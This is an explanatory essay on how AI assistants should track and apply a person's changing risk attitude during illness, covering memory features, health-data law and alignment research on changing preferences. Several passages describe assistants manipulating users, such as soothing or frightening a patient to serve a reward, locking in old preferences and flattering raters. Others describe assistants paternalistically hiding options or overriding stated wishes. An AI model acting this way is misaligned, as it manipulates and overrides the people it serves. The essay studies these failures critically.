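General-purpose assistants also store information about people's preferences and health. ChatGPT users can control two kinds of memory. According to OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*, saved memories are details the user has explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember, while a separate setting lets it draw on past chats. These roughly correspond to stated and inferred attitudes, although a past chat can also contain an explicit statement.

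OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* described a design that kept health conversations and memories in a separate space, where other chats could not use them. In July 2026 OpenAI dropped this separation for its new service. *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 70% of health conversations among people with access took place outside the separate space. US users can now connect medical records and let ChatGPT draw on them in any conversation. This access can help an assistant connect a user's refusal of an investment with an illness, but a conversation about money may also expose more than the user expected.

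OpenAI warns that connected records may be out of date, such as by listing a medication the person has stopped taking. According to OpenAI's help page *Health in ChatGPT*, users can mark a condition as no longer current. They can also disconnect a source, and OpenAI then deletes the synced data within 30 days. Conversations that use health data can create memories, but the synced records do not create them directly.

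Correcting one part of the record may not correct the rest. OpenAI tells users who want to remove a remembered fact completely to delete it from saved memories, chats, files and connected apps. If the woman marked her illness as over, the assistant might still have a memory that she wants to avoid financial risk. Linking each remembered preference to the circumstances behind it would let the assistant ask her whether the preference still holds when the illness ends.

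Anthropic's assistant, Claude, has a more restrictive default. Engadget's *Claude's memory now works across both chats and Cowork sessions* quotes Anthropic as saying that Claude does not store sensitive topics such as health unless the user turns on a setting. With the setting on, users see a notice each time Claude saves something on one of these topics, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. Turning it on does not add earlier conversations. TechRepublic's *Claude Memory Now Follows You Into Cowork* reports that users can edit or delete individual memories by topic, but a separate setting controls whether Claude can search past chats.

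Leaving health out of the record protects privacy but can remove the reason for a preference. Claude might remember that the woman wants safe investments but not that she said so during treatment. It would then have nothing in memory to suggest asking again when she recovers. She could solve this without disclosing her illness by asking Claude to remember that the preference is temporary and to ask again in June.

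### Whether models use a stored attitude correctly

A good record helps only if the model applies it. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, tested whether they could give small open language models a particular risk attitude. They first used a 13-question scale from personal finance, on which a higher score means more willingness to take risks. Prompts in a neutral, bold or cautious tone produced these average scores:

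| Model | Neutral | Bold | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.8 | 31.2 | 21.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 25.6 | 42.2 | 14.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 22.7 | 44.6 | 15.9 |

The two models trained to follow instructions responded most strongly, with cautious scores close to 13, the lowest possible. If an assistant reacted this way to a note that the woman had become "more cautious", it might steer her away from every risk, including small ones she would accept with a gamma of 2.

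Wang and colleagues also tried to match the models to an exact utility function. Prompts changed the models' risk attitudes only in a general direction, and giving them examples of choices worked unreliably. Further training on such choices was the most stable and effective method. But a risk attitude trained into a model is harder to inspect, correct or remove when it expires than a written entry. For financial decisions, it may be better to keep the entry outside the model, calculate the value of each option with ordinary software, and use the language model to explain the result.

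These models were much smaller than the ones behind today's leading assistants, which may follow a risk profile more precisely. The experiments also used a fixed target, so they do not show whether a model would detect a change in a person's circumstances.

Developers could test this by giving an assistant the specimen entry and one new fact, then asking for advice about the toss. If the woman has moved house, the assistant should use the entry as before. If her insurer has fixed her costs, it should recalculate. If she has finished treatment, it should ask whether she still feels the same. The test should count unnecessary questions as well as missed changes, because otherwise an assistant that questioned every preference would pass.

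### When a record reveals an illness

A fall in risk tolerance can suggest that someone is ill, but the rating alone is weak evidence. In the German study, ratings of 3 or below were only slightly more common after a health shock than in the matched group. Learning that someone gave such a rating would therefore raise the probability of a recent health shock only from about 5% to 6%.

The rest of the record reveals much more. A sharp fall in March, a note about uncertain care costs and a reminder to ask again after a scan leave little doubt that she is ill. An insurer, employer or lender who saw these entries could use them against her.

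The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines health data as personal data about someone's physical or mental health that reveal their health status. It prohibits organisations from processing such data unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted this protection broadly. In a 2022 Lithuanian case, it held that the rules on sensitive data also cover data that reveal sensitive information indirectly, such as a partner's name, which can reveal someone's sexual orientation. In a 2023 case involving Meta, it held that the prohibition applies whether or not the information revealed is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it.

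By this reasoning, a gamma of 2 with no explanation is probably not health data, because it reveals little about health. An entry that links a refusal to a scan almost certainly is health data, and so is a label such as "probably ill" that a system inferred from the woman's choices, even if she is well. A developer therefore cannot avoid the rules by inferring health instead of asking about it.

The GDPR also requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to store it no longer than necessary, so in the EU an expiry date helps with compliance as well as prediction. An assistant can reduce the risk further by keeping the reason for a reminder separate from the reminder itself, which can say "Ask again on 9 April" without mentioning the scan. If a brokerage needs to know how to invest the woman's savings, the assistant can send it the largest loss she will accept and the date to check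 again, without the medical details.

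## Which of a person's attitudes over time should count

An assistant's record may show that the woman would have taken the coin toss last spring and would refuse it now, and both entries may be correct. For most choices, the assistant can use the newer entry. But some decisions span a change in her health, because she left instructions while she was well or is choosing now for a time when her health will be different.

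*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) begins with a case of this kind. Because of health problems, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. She later tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. If the assistant obeys, her first request was pointless, because it was meant to bind her later. If it refuses, it overrules her present self, the only one it can still consult.

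### A model in which the evaluator changes

AI researchers usually describe a decision problem as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a rule T for how actions change the state, and a reward function R that scores each step. The system looks for a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that maximizes the expected total reward. R never changes, so the question of whose scores count does not arise.

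Carroll and colleagues extend this to a Dynamic Reward MDP, which has five parts:

⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

Θ (theta) is the set of "cognitive states" the person can be in. A cognitive state θ includes anything that affects how they evaluate events, such as their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function R_θ. The rule T now gives the probability of the next state of the world and the next cognitive state together, so the system's actions can change the person as well as the world.

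A single event can therefore have several scores. In certainty equivalents, accepting the toss is worth about 2.5 more to the woman than declining it when her gamma is 1, and about 4.5 less when her gamma is 2. Carroll and colleagues call a problem normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have. Hers is ambiguous because accepting every toss is best by one of her attitudes and worst by the other. Better data about her would not remove the ambiguity, since the analysis already assumes that the system knows all her reward functions exactly.

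### Eight ways to choose the evaluator

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a system could pursue when preferences change. To see how they differ, suppose the woman gets the same toss once a year for three years, starting with 100 each time. She is well in the first year and ill in the other two. Her gamma rises from 1 to 2 when she falls ill, unless the assistant describes her prognosis in soothing terms, which keeps it at 1. The assistant runs her account and can accept or decline each toss for her. Inaction means declining every toss and not mentioning her prognosis.

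The simplest objectives differ only in which attitude does the scoring:

real-time: R_θ₀ + R_θ₁ + R_θ₂ + …

initial: R_θ₀ + R_θ₀ + R_θ₀ + …

final: R_θH + R_θH + R_θH + …

The real-time objective scores each year by the attitude she has that year. If the assistant doesn't soothe her, it can score at most 2.5, by accepting the first toss and declining the others. If it soothes her, she stays bold and the total is 7.4. The assistant therefore scores best by keeping her calm enough to go on gambling, which she never asked it to do. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning on clicks optimize something close to this objective.

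They also construct a case in which real-time scoring favors influencing a person who would prefer to be left alone in either of two cognitive states. In the first state, the person gives 5 points to being left alone and 0 to being influenced. In the second, which the influence brings about, the person gives 25 to being left alone and 20 to being influenced. The system earns more over time by moving the person to the second state because the scores there are higher.

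The final objective scores the whole period by the attitude she ends up with. This is appealing because people often judge better in hindsight. But the assistant again does best by soothing her, since she will approve of all three tosses if she ends up bold and none if she ends up cautious. Her earlier attitudes can't count against the influence. Carroll and colleagues compare this objective to the standard training of chatbots on human ratings, because raters judge an answer after it has affected them. They suggest that this helps explain why chatbots flatter.

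The initial objective scores everything by her attitude at the start, so the assistant accepts all three tosses, although she would refuse the last two. If it needs her consent, it has a reason to soothe her so that she keeps consenting. Carroll and colleagues use the term lock-in for a system holding a person to the preferences they had when it learned them. Retraining the system on her newer answers may not end the lock-in, because a person it has kept in one state will express the same preferences again.

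The initial objective, which serves the attitudes a person starts with, can also lead an assistant to change those attitudes. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would come to hate it if he became one. An assistant that serves his original ambition will persuade him to become a poet and then keep him from quitting, even though he is unhappy.

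| Objective | Whose attitude evaluates | What happens to the three tosses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Hers at each moment | Soothes her, accepts all | Influence |
| Final | Hers at the end | Soothes her, accepts all | Influence, with no check from earlier attitudes |
| Initial | Hers at the start | Accepts all | Lock-in |
| Natural shifts | Those she would have had without the assistant | Accepts the first only | Cannot count improvements the assistant brings about |
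| Constrained real-time | Hers at each moment, if the assistant leaves their course unchanged | Accepts the first only | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic | Hers now, looking one step ahead | Accepts the first only | Cannot plan, and may still influence |
| Privileged | One that the developer selects | Accepts all or none | Somebody has to select it |
| ParetoUD | All of them, each with a veto | Declines all | Inaction |

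The three objectives that lead the assistant to accept only the first toss seem to give the right answer, but they do so because they ignore or forbid any change the assistant might cause. Suppose the woman became cautious because she wrongly believed that her illness was terminal. Correcting her would change how her attitudes develop, so the constrained objective would require the assistant to leave her mistaken. Under the natural-shifts objective, the assistant could correct her but would still judge her choices by the cautious attitude that the mistake caused.

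Looking only a short way ahead weakens some of an assistant's bad incentives. Suppose soothing her would lose 10 points by her own scoring, because it strains her trust. It gains about 2.5 points for each year of illness, so an assistant that maximises real-time scores would do it only if it looked at least five years into the illness. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result, but they also show that short horizons create other bad incentives. For instance, a system that looks one step ahead will serve clickbait because it doesn't count the trust it loses later.

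ParetoUD, Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, is the most cautious of the eight. It allows a policy only if the person would rate it at least as highly as inaction under every attitude they could come to hold. It then excludes any policy that could be made better under one of those attitudes without being made worse under another. This works when the person would have some preference in common under all of them. Someone stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher may prefer either career to staying stuck, whichever they end up choosing, so an assistant may encourage either. But the woman would favor each toss under some of her possible attitudes and oppose it under others. The assistant would have to decline even the toss she wanted while she was well, because she might later have come to dislike it.

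### Why a fuller description of the person does not settle it

Adding health, remaining time and θ to the state, and using a single reward function that depends on them, improves predictions, but someone must still decide which of the person's attitudes should count. Carroll and colleagues point out that the new function either scores each step by the person's attitude at that step, which is the real-time objective again, or leaves the choice of evaluator open. They also prove that once someone has chosen an objective, an ordinary MDP can always represent it if the state includes the full history.

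Suppose the woman, while well, can commit to a toss that will take place in a year, when she expects to be ill. A model with gamma as a function of health correctly predicts that she would accept the toss if asked today and refuse it if asked in a year. The assistant then has two correct values of gamma for one decision and no rule for choosing between them. Adding her life expectancy to the model would improve both predictions, but the assistant would still need a rule for choosing.

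A formula also can't determine from the scores alone which attitudes should count. Carroll and colleagues describe Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want to if he came to believe them, and Diana, who is tired and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise but is glad of it afterward. Many people would protect Bob and at least consider nudging Diana, but the two problems have the same mathematical structure, so no rule that uses only the scores could treat them differently. Soothing the woman could likewise be manipulation or ordinary kindness to a frightened person, and the two gammas would be the same in either case.

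### Agreeing to the change in advance

Someone might reply that a health-conditioned utility function removes the conflict if the person has endorsed it. The argument runs as follows:

1. One function describes the woman in both conditions, with a gamma of 1 when she is well and 2 when she is ill.
2. While well, she foresees this.
3. While well, she wants the assistant to follow her cautious attitude once she is ill.
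4. Once ill, she still wants this, and accepts that her bolder attitude governed her choices while she was well.
5. If all her attitudes support the same rule, they do not conflict.

The assistant should therefore follow the function.

When the premises are true, the argument succeeds. She then values a toss taken in health at +2.5 and one taken in illness at −4.5, whether she is well or ill when she judges them. Accepting the first toss and declining the other two is best under both reward functions, so the problem is no longer normatively ambiguous. Her change of attitude is no more troubling than wanting a coat in winter. Many people probably think about illness this way and would say they wouldn't want to worry about investments if they were seriously ill.

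The second premise fails if the change surprises her. She might have expected illness to make her bolder, since she would have less to lose, and asked the assistant to invest accordingly. If illness makes her cautious instead, the function she endorsed doesn't describe her, and an assistant that followed it would take risks with savings she wants kept safe.

The third premise fails in Alice's case. She foresaw her later request and rejected it in advance. A function that predicted her cravings would be accurate, but she had asked the assistant not to act on them.

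The fourth premise is the hardest to establish. Suppose the woman agreed, while well, that the assistant should move her savings into safe assets after a serious diagnosis. Now that she is ill, she wants to put some of the money into her daughter's business, and says that when she agreed to the plan, she had no idea what being ill would be like. Her earlier endorsement of the plan conflicts with her present rejection of it, which is the original problem again. Asking her to endorse her endorsement wouldn't help, because her attitude to binding herself can change too.

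Even if a person fully agrees in advance to a change in her attitude to risk, her agreement covers only the causes she considered. She may have accepted that illness would change her attitude, but not that the AI assistant would change it. Her agreement is still good evidence of what she would want, especially if she described the change in detail and has not since objected to it, but it doesn't give her earlier attitude permanent authority.

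### Earlier wishes and present interests

Philosophers and lawyers have long argued about a similar conflict over advance directives, in which people state what medical care they want if they can no longer decide. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the philosopher Ronald Dworkin discusses Margo, who has Alzheimer's disease and enjoys her days. He supposes that she had signed a document refusing life-saving treatment if she became demented. Dworkin distinguishes experiential interests, such as pleasure and comfort, from critical interests, which concern what makes a life good as a whole. He argues that Margo's earlier decision should stand because it expressed her critical interests and she can no longer form a new judgement about them.

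The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that decisions should follow the patient's current interests. People who sign directives often know little about life with dementia, and by the time they experience it they can no longer revise what they wrote. Dresser also doubts that most people care as much as Dworkin thinks about giving their lives an overall shape. On this view, doctors should not let a contented woman die of a treatable infection to honour a preference she no longer has.

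The dispute has limited bearing on the coin toss. Dworkin gives earlier wishes authority because the patient has lost the ability to replace them. The woman still has that ability, since she can understand the offer, compare it with what she wanted last year and give reasons for refusing. By his argument, her present judgement therefore replaces her earlier one. Neither a diagnosis nor a high gamma shows that she has lost this ability.

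Dresser's view does not always favour the latest request, because a person's present interests can differ from what they are asking for. Alice still has an interest in her health when she orders fast food. Unlike the woman, Alice predicted this request while she was able to judge, and asked for help resisting it. If someone has asked an assistant to bind them in this way, the assistant has a reason to delay or question the later request. Without such an instruction, the present attitude of a person who can still decide should govern present choices.

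Pettigrew offers a compromise in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). He treats a person's past, present and future selves somewhat like members of a group, and proposes that the person choose using a weighted average of these selves' utilities. He doesn't think rationality fixes a single set of weights. Past selves may deserve some weight, for example if they made sacrifices that benefit the present self.

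With the utility curves used earlier, log(c) when the woman is well and −100/c when she is ill, accepting the toss raises her healthy self's utility by 0.024 and lowers her ill self's by 0.048. If w is the weight on her healthy self, she should accept when

w × 0.024 > (1 − w) × 0.048

which requires w to be more than about 66%. An assistant that gave both selves equal weight would decline.

The result depends on how one compares a unit of utility between the two selves. If every thousand mattered twice as much to her when ill, the threshold would rise to about 80%. Her choices about coin tosses would stay the same, so they cannot show which threshold is right. Carroll and colleagues raise the same difficulty for the real-time objective, which also adds up scores from different selves. Pettigrew's method makes the compromise explicit, but an assistant would need a source other than her gambles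 for both the weights and the common scale.

### How stable treatment wishes are

Advance instructions are less reliable when people's wishes change as their health declines. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviews 25 studies covering 5,711 patients. In ten of the studies, at least half of the patients changed their goals or their wishes about treatment or place of death at least once.

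That figure probably overstates how much people changed their minds. Murali and colleagues counted any change during a study, and used the highest proportion when a study reported several. Among the better studies, the proportion of patients who changed was 7 percentage points higher for each additional interview (95% confidence interval 2 to 12), while the length of the study made no clear difference. Inconsistent answers alone could produce this pattern. If a patient's wishes never changed but they gave the opposite answer to a yes-or-no question 10% of the time, they would appear to change in 18% of studies with two interviews and 52% of those with seven, also a rise of about 7 points per interview.

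Some of the changes were probably real, however, because they were related to what was happening in patients' lives. In one study, people who had recently been in hospital were more likely to switch to wanting to die at home. In another, people who felt hopeless were more likely to switch from wanting to extend life to wanting to improve its quality.

Other studies suggest that stability depends on the wish and on how people express it:

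| Study | Who took part | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Murali and colleagues | 5,711 seriously ill patients in 25 studies | At least half changed in 10 studies |
| *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* | Frail older people over 24 weeks | 61% stable on extending life, at least 80% on five other preferences |
| Lou and colleagues | 5,646 older Americans, 2012–2018 | 12% changed a living-will request to limit treatment |

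*The stability of care preferences following acute illness* asked people how important various aims were to them. Their answers were least stable for extending life and most stable for being comfortable, at 86%. The figure in *Change of Health and Change of Preferences on Life-Sustaining Treatment* (Lou, Bern-Klug and Liu, 2021) may be low because people revise a legal document less readily than an answer to an interviewer. Many of the older adults in that study may also have been in fairly good health.

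It is less clear how well people predict their own wishes. *End-of-Life Care Preferences of Older Patients with Multimorbidity* found that most older patients with several illnesses would accept treatments such as resuscitation or ventilation in their current state of health, but fewer would accept them when asked to imagine being terminally ill or dependent on others. The patients may have predicted their wishes correctly, since the imagined states were worse than their own. Or they may have imagined those states as worse than they would find them, as Dresser's argument suggests. To find out, researchers would need to ask the same people again once they had reached the state they had imagined.

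None of this evidence measures attitudes to financial risk, and it comes from a narrow population. According to *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time*, most research has followed white older people living at home in North America or Europe. The finding about extending life matters most for an assistant, because a person's wishes about survival gambles depend on how much they want to live longer. The assistant should be slow to rely on an old statement that the woman would try anything to live longer, and quicker to rely on an old statement that she wants to be comfortable.

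Murali and colleagues conclude that doctors should prepare patients to make decisions as they arise, and rely less on wishes recorded in advance. This is sound advice while a patient can still answer. Once she cannot, her last answer may not be the best guide, since it may reflect one bad week. If she gave the same answer in five interviews and a different one in the sixth, the repeated answer is probably a better guide, unless something in her condition explains the change.

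### When an assistant moves the attitude it is following

Besides responding to how illness changes the woman's attitude, the assistant may also explain the illness to her. In three studies in Murali and colleagues' review, patients who misunderstood their prognosis were more likely to change their wishes, and in one of these studies the shift was towards aggressive treatment. These are associations, but they suggest that explaining a prognosis could change the wishes an assistant is trying to learn.

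The wording of an explanation can matter too. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, cite the finding that people view a treatment more favourably when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, even though the probabilities are the same. They also note that people often form preferences while answering a question, so asking can influence those preferences. An assistant that asks the woman every week whether she still feels safe with her investments may lead her to worry about them. However, the framing experiments concern single choices and do not show that a chatbot's wording can change someone's gamma for months.

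Whether the assistant pushes her toward boldness or caution would depend on what the developer rewards. In the three-toss example, the assistant scored best by keeping her bold. If it were trained to reduce her complaints instead, it might learn to frighten her, because someone who holds only safe assets has few losses to complain about. The assistant would then appear from her record to be respecting her caution, even though it had caused it.

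Some influence on her is unavoidable, since even withholding a prognosis affects her. Kanwal and Tran therefore propose limiting influence rather than banning it. They model preferences as four layers that change at different speeds: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and values. The woman may want relief from worry today, need her savings to last through treatment, see herself as someone who provides for her children, and value security in general. A refusal that comes from wanting relief may pass within a week, but one that comes from the other layers probably won't.

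A system may then pursue the person's well-being only within five constraints:

| Constraint | What it requires | Example for the woman |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Do not set the layers against each other | Do not use her wish for relief to undo her plan to pay for care |
| Reflective endorsement | She should approve of the course of events when she looks back | She does not regret how it advised her |
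| Bounded influence | Limit how far and how fast her preferences move | Do not talk her from a gamma of 2 to 1 in an evening |
| Epistemic integrity | Do not make her factual beliefs less accurate | Do not shade her prognosis |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | Keep options open when her preferences are unclear | Do not buy an irreversible annuity while her attitude is unsettled |

For bounded influence, Kanwal and Tran compare the person's expected preferences under the system with those under a baseline, and limit both the gap at each step and the sum of the gaps. Suppose the woman's gamma would be 2 after a plain explanation from her doctor, but is 1.7 when she talks to the assistant. The gap of 0.3 would satisfy a monthly limit of 0.5, but twelve monthly gaps of that size add up to 3.6, which would break an annual limit of 2. If the baseline were no explanation, the same conversations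 might produce a much larger gap or none.

Kanwal and Tran object that ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing, and their constraints leave an assistant more room to help. For example, an assistant could correct the woman's belief that she is dying, which improves her beliefs even if it also changes her attitude. But Kanwal and Tran leave the limits and the baseline for others to set, and they have not tested the proposal on people. Reflective endorsement also has the same weakness as the final objective, because it depends on what she thinks at the end, which the system may have shaped. The limit on influence only reduces this problem. The layers also don't settle whose evaluation counts. If her present wish for safety conflicts with a long-standing commitment to her children's future, someone still has to decide which has priority.

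*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the problem from one user to a population. It examines how the strength of alignment interacts with a changing environment, the shape of social networks and differences between people. This matters for risk attitudes because systems often learn what is normal from other users. If a widely used assistant made patients bolder by soothing them all in the same way, its developers could mistake that boldness for how patients naturally feel.

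An assistant can at least track its own influence on an individual's choices by recording, next to each choice, what it had told her about her prognosis and in what words. If she became cautious just after one of its explanations, it should count her refusal as weaker evidence of a lasting change in her attitude to risk, and ask again after she has talked to her doctor.

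## Respecting a changed attitude without paternalism

An assistant can estimate the woman's risk attitude correctly and still wrong her by acting on the estimate without her agreement. Thoma (2023), in *Merely Means Paternalist?*, defines paternalism as interference with a person's actions or affairs, without her consent, for her own good. An assistant acts paternalistically if it leaves the coin toss out of the offers it shows her because it thinks she should avoid risk while she is ill, even though she can still find the toss herself.

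### Overriding a real change, or assuming one

An assistant may mistake a real change of attitude for a bias and overrule it. It may also assume that someone has become cautious because she is old or ill, when she has not. The table tests for both failures using the coin toss and the earlier choice between a therapy that guarantees 30 months of life and one that gives an even chance of 12 or 48 months. The patient values the riskier therapy as much as a guaranteed 32.1 months.

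| | Overriding a real change | Assuming caution |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | Her gamma has risen to 2, but the assistant blames fear and accepts the toss for her. Cost: 4.5 | Her gamma is still 1, but the assistant hides the toss because she is ill. Cost: 2.5 |
| Therapy | The patient used to be cautious and now wants the riskier therapy, but the assistant blames desperation and steers him to the safer one. Cost: 2.1 months | The assistant assumes that a man of 80 wants the safer therapy and never mentions the other. Cost: 2.1 months |

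The costs are differences in certainty equivalents, so they measure what each person loses by their own standards. The woman would probably notice if the assistant gambled against her stated wishes. She is much less likely to notice an offer it never made, because that would not appear on her bank statement.

Assumptions about ill people can also lead an assistant to make the opposite mistake, pressing a hopeful gamble on a cancer patient who would prefer the safe bet.

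Clatterbuck and colleagues list calibration to a user's demographic group among the ways a developer could set an AI system's risk attitude. This would be a poor choice for someone who has just fallen ill, since the average effect of illness is small and people differ widely. Target-date retirement funds move savings out of shares as the investor ages and, according to Capponi and colleagues, adjust only for age. But the investor picks the fund and can read its schedule in advance. An assistant that applied the same schedule to the woman's savings because of her diagnosis would be doing so without her agreement.

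### The argument for leaning against a client

There is a serious case for sometimes going against what a client wants. Capponi and colleagues consider a client who wants to hold fewer shares in a recession. Finance research has often found that shares offer a better return for their risk during recessions, so this client would be selling when she has the most to gain from keeping them.

They judge the result by the Sharpe ratio, a portfolio's average return above the safe rate divided by the standard deviation of its returns. In their model, cutting the client's holding of shares in a recession lowers the ratio by more than increasing it by the same amount raises the ratio. They suggest that the robo-adviser keep a fixed proportion in shares throughout the business cycle, as a compromise between following the client and doing the opposite.

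An example with invented figures shows how this works. Suppose that one year in five is a recession. Shares beat the safe asset by an average of 4 percentage points in ordinary years, with a standard deviation of 20%, and by 9 points in recessions, with a standard deviation of 25%. The client keeps half her savings in shares in ordinary years, and the table compares three proportions she could hold in recessions. Its last two columns give the certain extra return that she would value as much as her portfolio during a recession, calculated as

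s × 9% − (γ/2) × s² × (25%)²

where s is the proportion in shares.

| Proportion in shares in recessions | Sharpe ratio over the whole cycle | Worth to her if gamma is 2 | Worth to her if gamma is 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36% | 0.229 | 2.4% | 1.6% |
| 50% | 0.236 | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| 64% | 0.238 | 3.2% | 0.6% |

If her gamma is 2 in every year, the adviser is right to resist the cut to 36%, which would lower both the Sharpe ratio and the portfolio's value to her. If her gamma rises to 4 in recessions, 36% is the best proportion for her, and an adviser that kept her at 50% would raise the Sharpe ratio but make her worse off.

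The argument therefore needs the premise that the client wants a higher return for each unit of risk. The Sharpe ratio cannot establish this, because it does not include gamma. Within a single recession, the ratio is 0.36 whether she holds a tenth of her savings in shares or all of them, so she cannot use it to decide how much risk to take.

The premise is more plausible if her caution is a passing mood that she would disown later. But in their tracking model, Capponi and colleagues treat extra caution in recessions as part of the client's true risk aversion. An adviser that holds her proportion steady in a recession therefore overrides her actual attitude, and they openly describe this as going against her wishes. They add that clients who distrust algorithms will forgive a machine less readily than a human adviser if the market then falls.

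The argument is even weaker for the woman who falls ill, because her diagnosis does not improve the expected return on shares the way a recession may. With the figures for an ordinary year, a rise in her gamma from 2 to 4 would therefore lower the best proportion in shares from 50% to 25%.

American robo-advisers have a legal duty to act in the client's best interest, but that duty does not settle whether her interest lies in a better ratio or in a portfolio she can live with. She could settle this herself by agreeing, while calm, that the adviser should ignore her requests to sell during a market fall. The adviser would then have her consent, at least until she withdrew it.

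### Why removing a bias can impose an attitude

An adviser that overrides a client's choice may claim that it is only helping her reach her own goals. Thoma calls this means paternalism, because it accepts the client's ends and overrides only her choice of means. It is easier to defend than ordinary paternalism, but it requires the adviser to know her ends and to have a better way of pursuing them than she does. If two roads lead equally well to her destination, forcing her to take the right-hand one does not help her.

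Thoma examines a method that seems to meet both requirements. It relies on cumulative prospect theory, which many economists regard as the best description of how people choose under risk. The theory measures outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually what the person has now. It gives losses extra weight and, like Buchak's risk function, lets an outcome count for more or less than its probability. To "debias" someone's choices, an economist estimates this model from their behaviour, discards the weights on losses and probabilities, and keeps the utility curve. The correct choice is then supposed to be the option with the highest expected utility on that curve.

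The woman with linear utility who squares her chances values the toss at 90 and refuses it. The economist treats the squaring as a bias and removes it, which raises the value to 110. An adviser using the method would accept the toss for her and say that doing so served her own goals.

Thoma rejects the method even assuming that expected utility is the right standard of rationality and that prospect theory describes people accurately. One reason is that the utility curve may leave out something the person cares about. The woman might dread the wait for the result, or mind a loss more than she would enjoy an equal gain. Someone else might make the same choices through a simple error. The economist cannot tell from their choices alone which weights to discard.

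The other reason is that the method imposes risk neutrality, which rationality does not require. Thoma describes a Cookie Monster who values every cookie equally, however many he has already eaten. Offered 47 cookies for certain or an even chance of 0 or 100, he takes the 47. His cousin, who values cookies in the same way, takes the gamble. The method would make the Cookie Monster gamble too, replacing his attitude to risk with his cousin's. Thoma holds that both choices are reasonable, and expected utility theory permits both, because it allows a curved utility function that partly reflects dislike of risk.

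If an adviser insists on consistency with expected utility theory, Thoma would have it change the person's preferences as little as possible. With a gamma of about 3, the toss is worth 90, which is the value the woman gives it, so her refusal would stand. The adviser would change only her answer to the toss a tenth of the size, from refusing to accepting, whereas debiasing would reverse both answers.

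An assistant can still correct false beliefs. If the woman thinks she would lose 50 if the toss went against her, telling her that she would lose 30 leaves the decision with her. Thoma also observes that an adviser who can ask people how they want to resolve an inconsistency arguably no longer needs to intervene at all.

A related mistake is to treat the attitude she had in good health as the real one, when her choices since the diagnosis are just as much her own. Thoma's *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics* (2021) discusses the economist Robert Sugden's criticism of theories that appeal to latent preferences and an inner rational agent. An assistant assumes such an agent if it decides that the woman's true gamma is 1 and that illness merely keeps her from acting on it.

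### Choosing when her attitude is unknown

An assistant sometimes has to choose for someone before it knows what she wants. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022) sets out the possible positions: the chooser may use any reasonable risk attitude, must use one particular attitude, or must defer to the attitude of the person affected.

According to Clatterbuck and colleagues, Buchak holds that someone choosing for another person should use that person's own risk attitude if they know it, and otherwise the most cautious reasonable attitude. Buchak gives the example of a driver who finds that the rear seatbelts in a shared car do not work. The driver would need the passengers' permission to drive with the belts broken, but not to repair them and arrive late, even if every passenger would have preferred to take the chance. Buchak (2026) connects taking risks for others with distributing benefits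 and burdens between people, and seeks a common principle for known and unknown attitudes.

One defence of the default is that we owe a stronger justification to someone who ends up badly off than to someone who only misses a gain. For example, the chance of winning more is a poor justification to offer someone who has lost the money for her care.

The rule protects the woman from an assistant that would ignore her refusal, provided that the refusal counts as knowledge of her attitude. But it can also reintroduce the assumption that ill people are cautious. Suppose she has 100, and the assistant decides that her diagnosis has made all its earlier evidence unreliable. Her attitude is now unknown, so the assistant adopts the most cautious reasonable gamma. Even a gamma of 3, well below the average in Sahm's American sample, would make it turn down an even chance of losing 30 or winning any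 sum, however large. If her gamma is still 1, taking an even chance of losing 30 or winning 1,000 is as good to her as having 277 for certain, but the assistant would decline it for her.

Clatterbuck and colleagues object to a cautious default. A financial planner who is more cautious than the client deprives them of a chance at something they value, and the client has reason to complain even if they lose no money. Counting a loss as worse than an equally large missed gain already assumes a strong aversion to risk. Clatterbuck and colleagues compare choosing a default to choosing between a medical test that misses more illnesses and one that raises more false alarms. Which error is worse depends on the consequences of each. They conclude that the default will partly reflect the developer's own attitude to risk, including fear of blame.

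The objection is especially strong for the patient because he may not get another chance at the riskier therapy if he takes the safer one, whereas a planner who invests too cautiously can change course next year. It may also be unclear which therapy is the cautious choice. If he wants above all to see a wedding, a guaranteed length of life doesn't help him if it ends before then. The assistant therefore has to learn what he is trying to protect before it can err on the side of caution.

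Buchak's default seems most defensible when the assistant cannot ask the person, the possible loss is severe, and the missed opportunity will arise again. If the assistant can ask, it should use a default only until the person answers.

### Proxy, tool and role

How far an assistant should follow her attitude also depends on its intended role. Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish proxy agents, which represent a user and should act as the user would, from off-the-shelf tools, which pursue good results with a risk attitude that the developer has largely fixed.

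They illustrate the difference with a financial adviser who secretly makes a reckless bet with a cautious client's retirement savings and wins. If the client was cautious only to end up with enough money, they have lost nothing. If the client cares how others handle their savings, the adviser has wronged them despite the profit. A proxy has to take the second view seriously, while a tool can rely on the first as long as the user knows what they have chosen.

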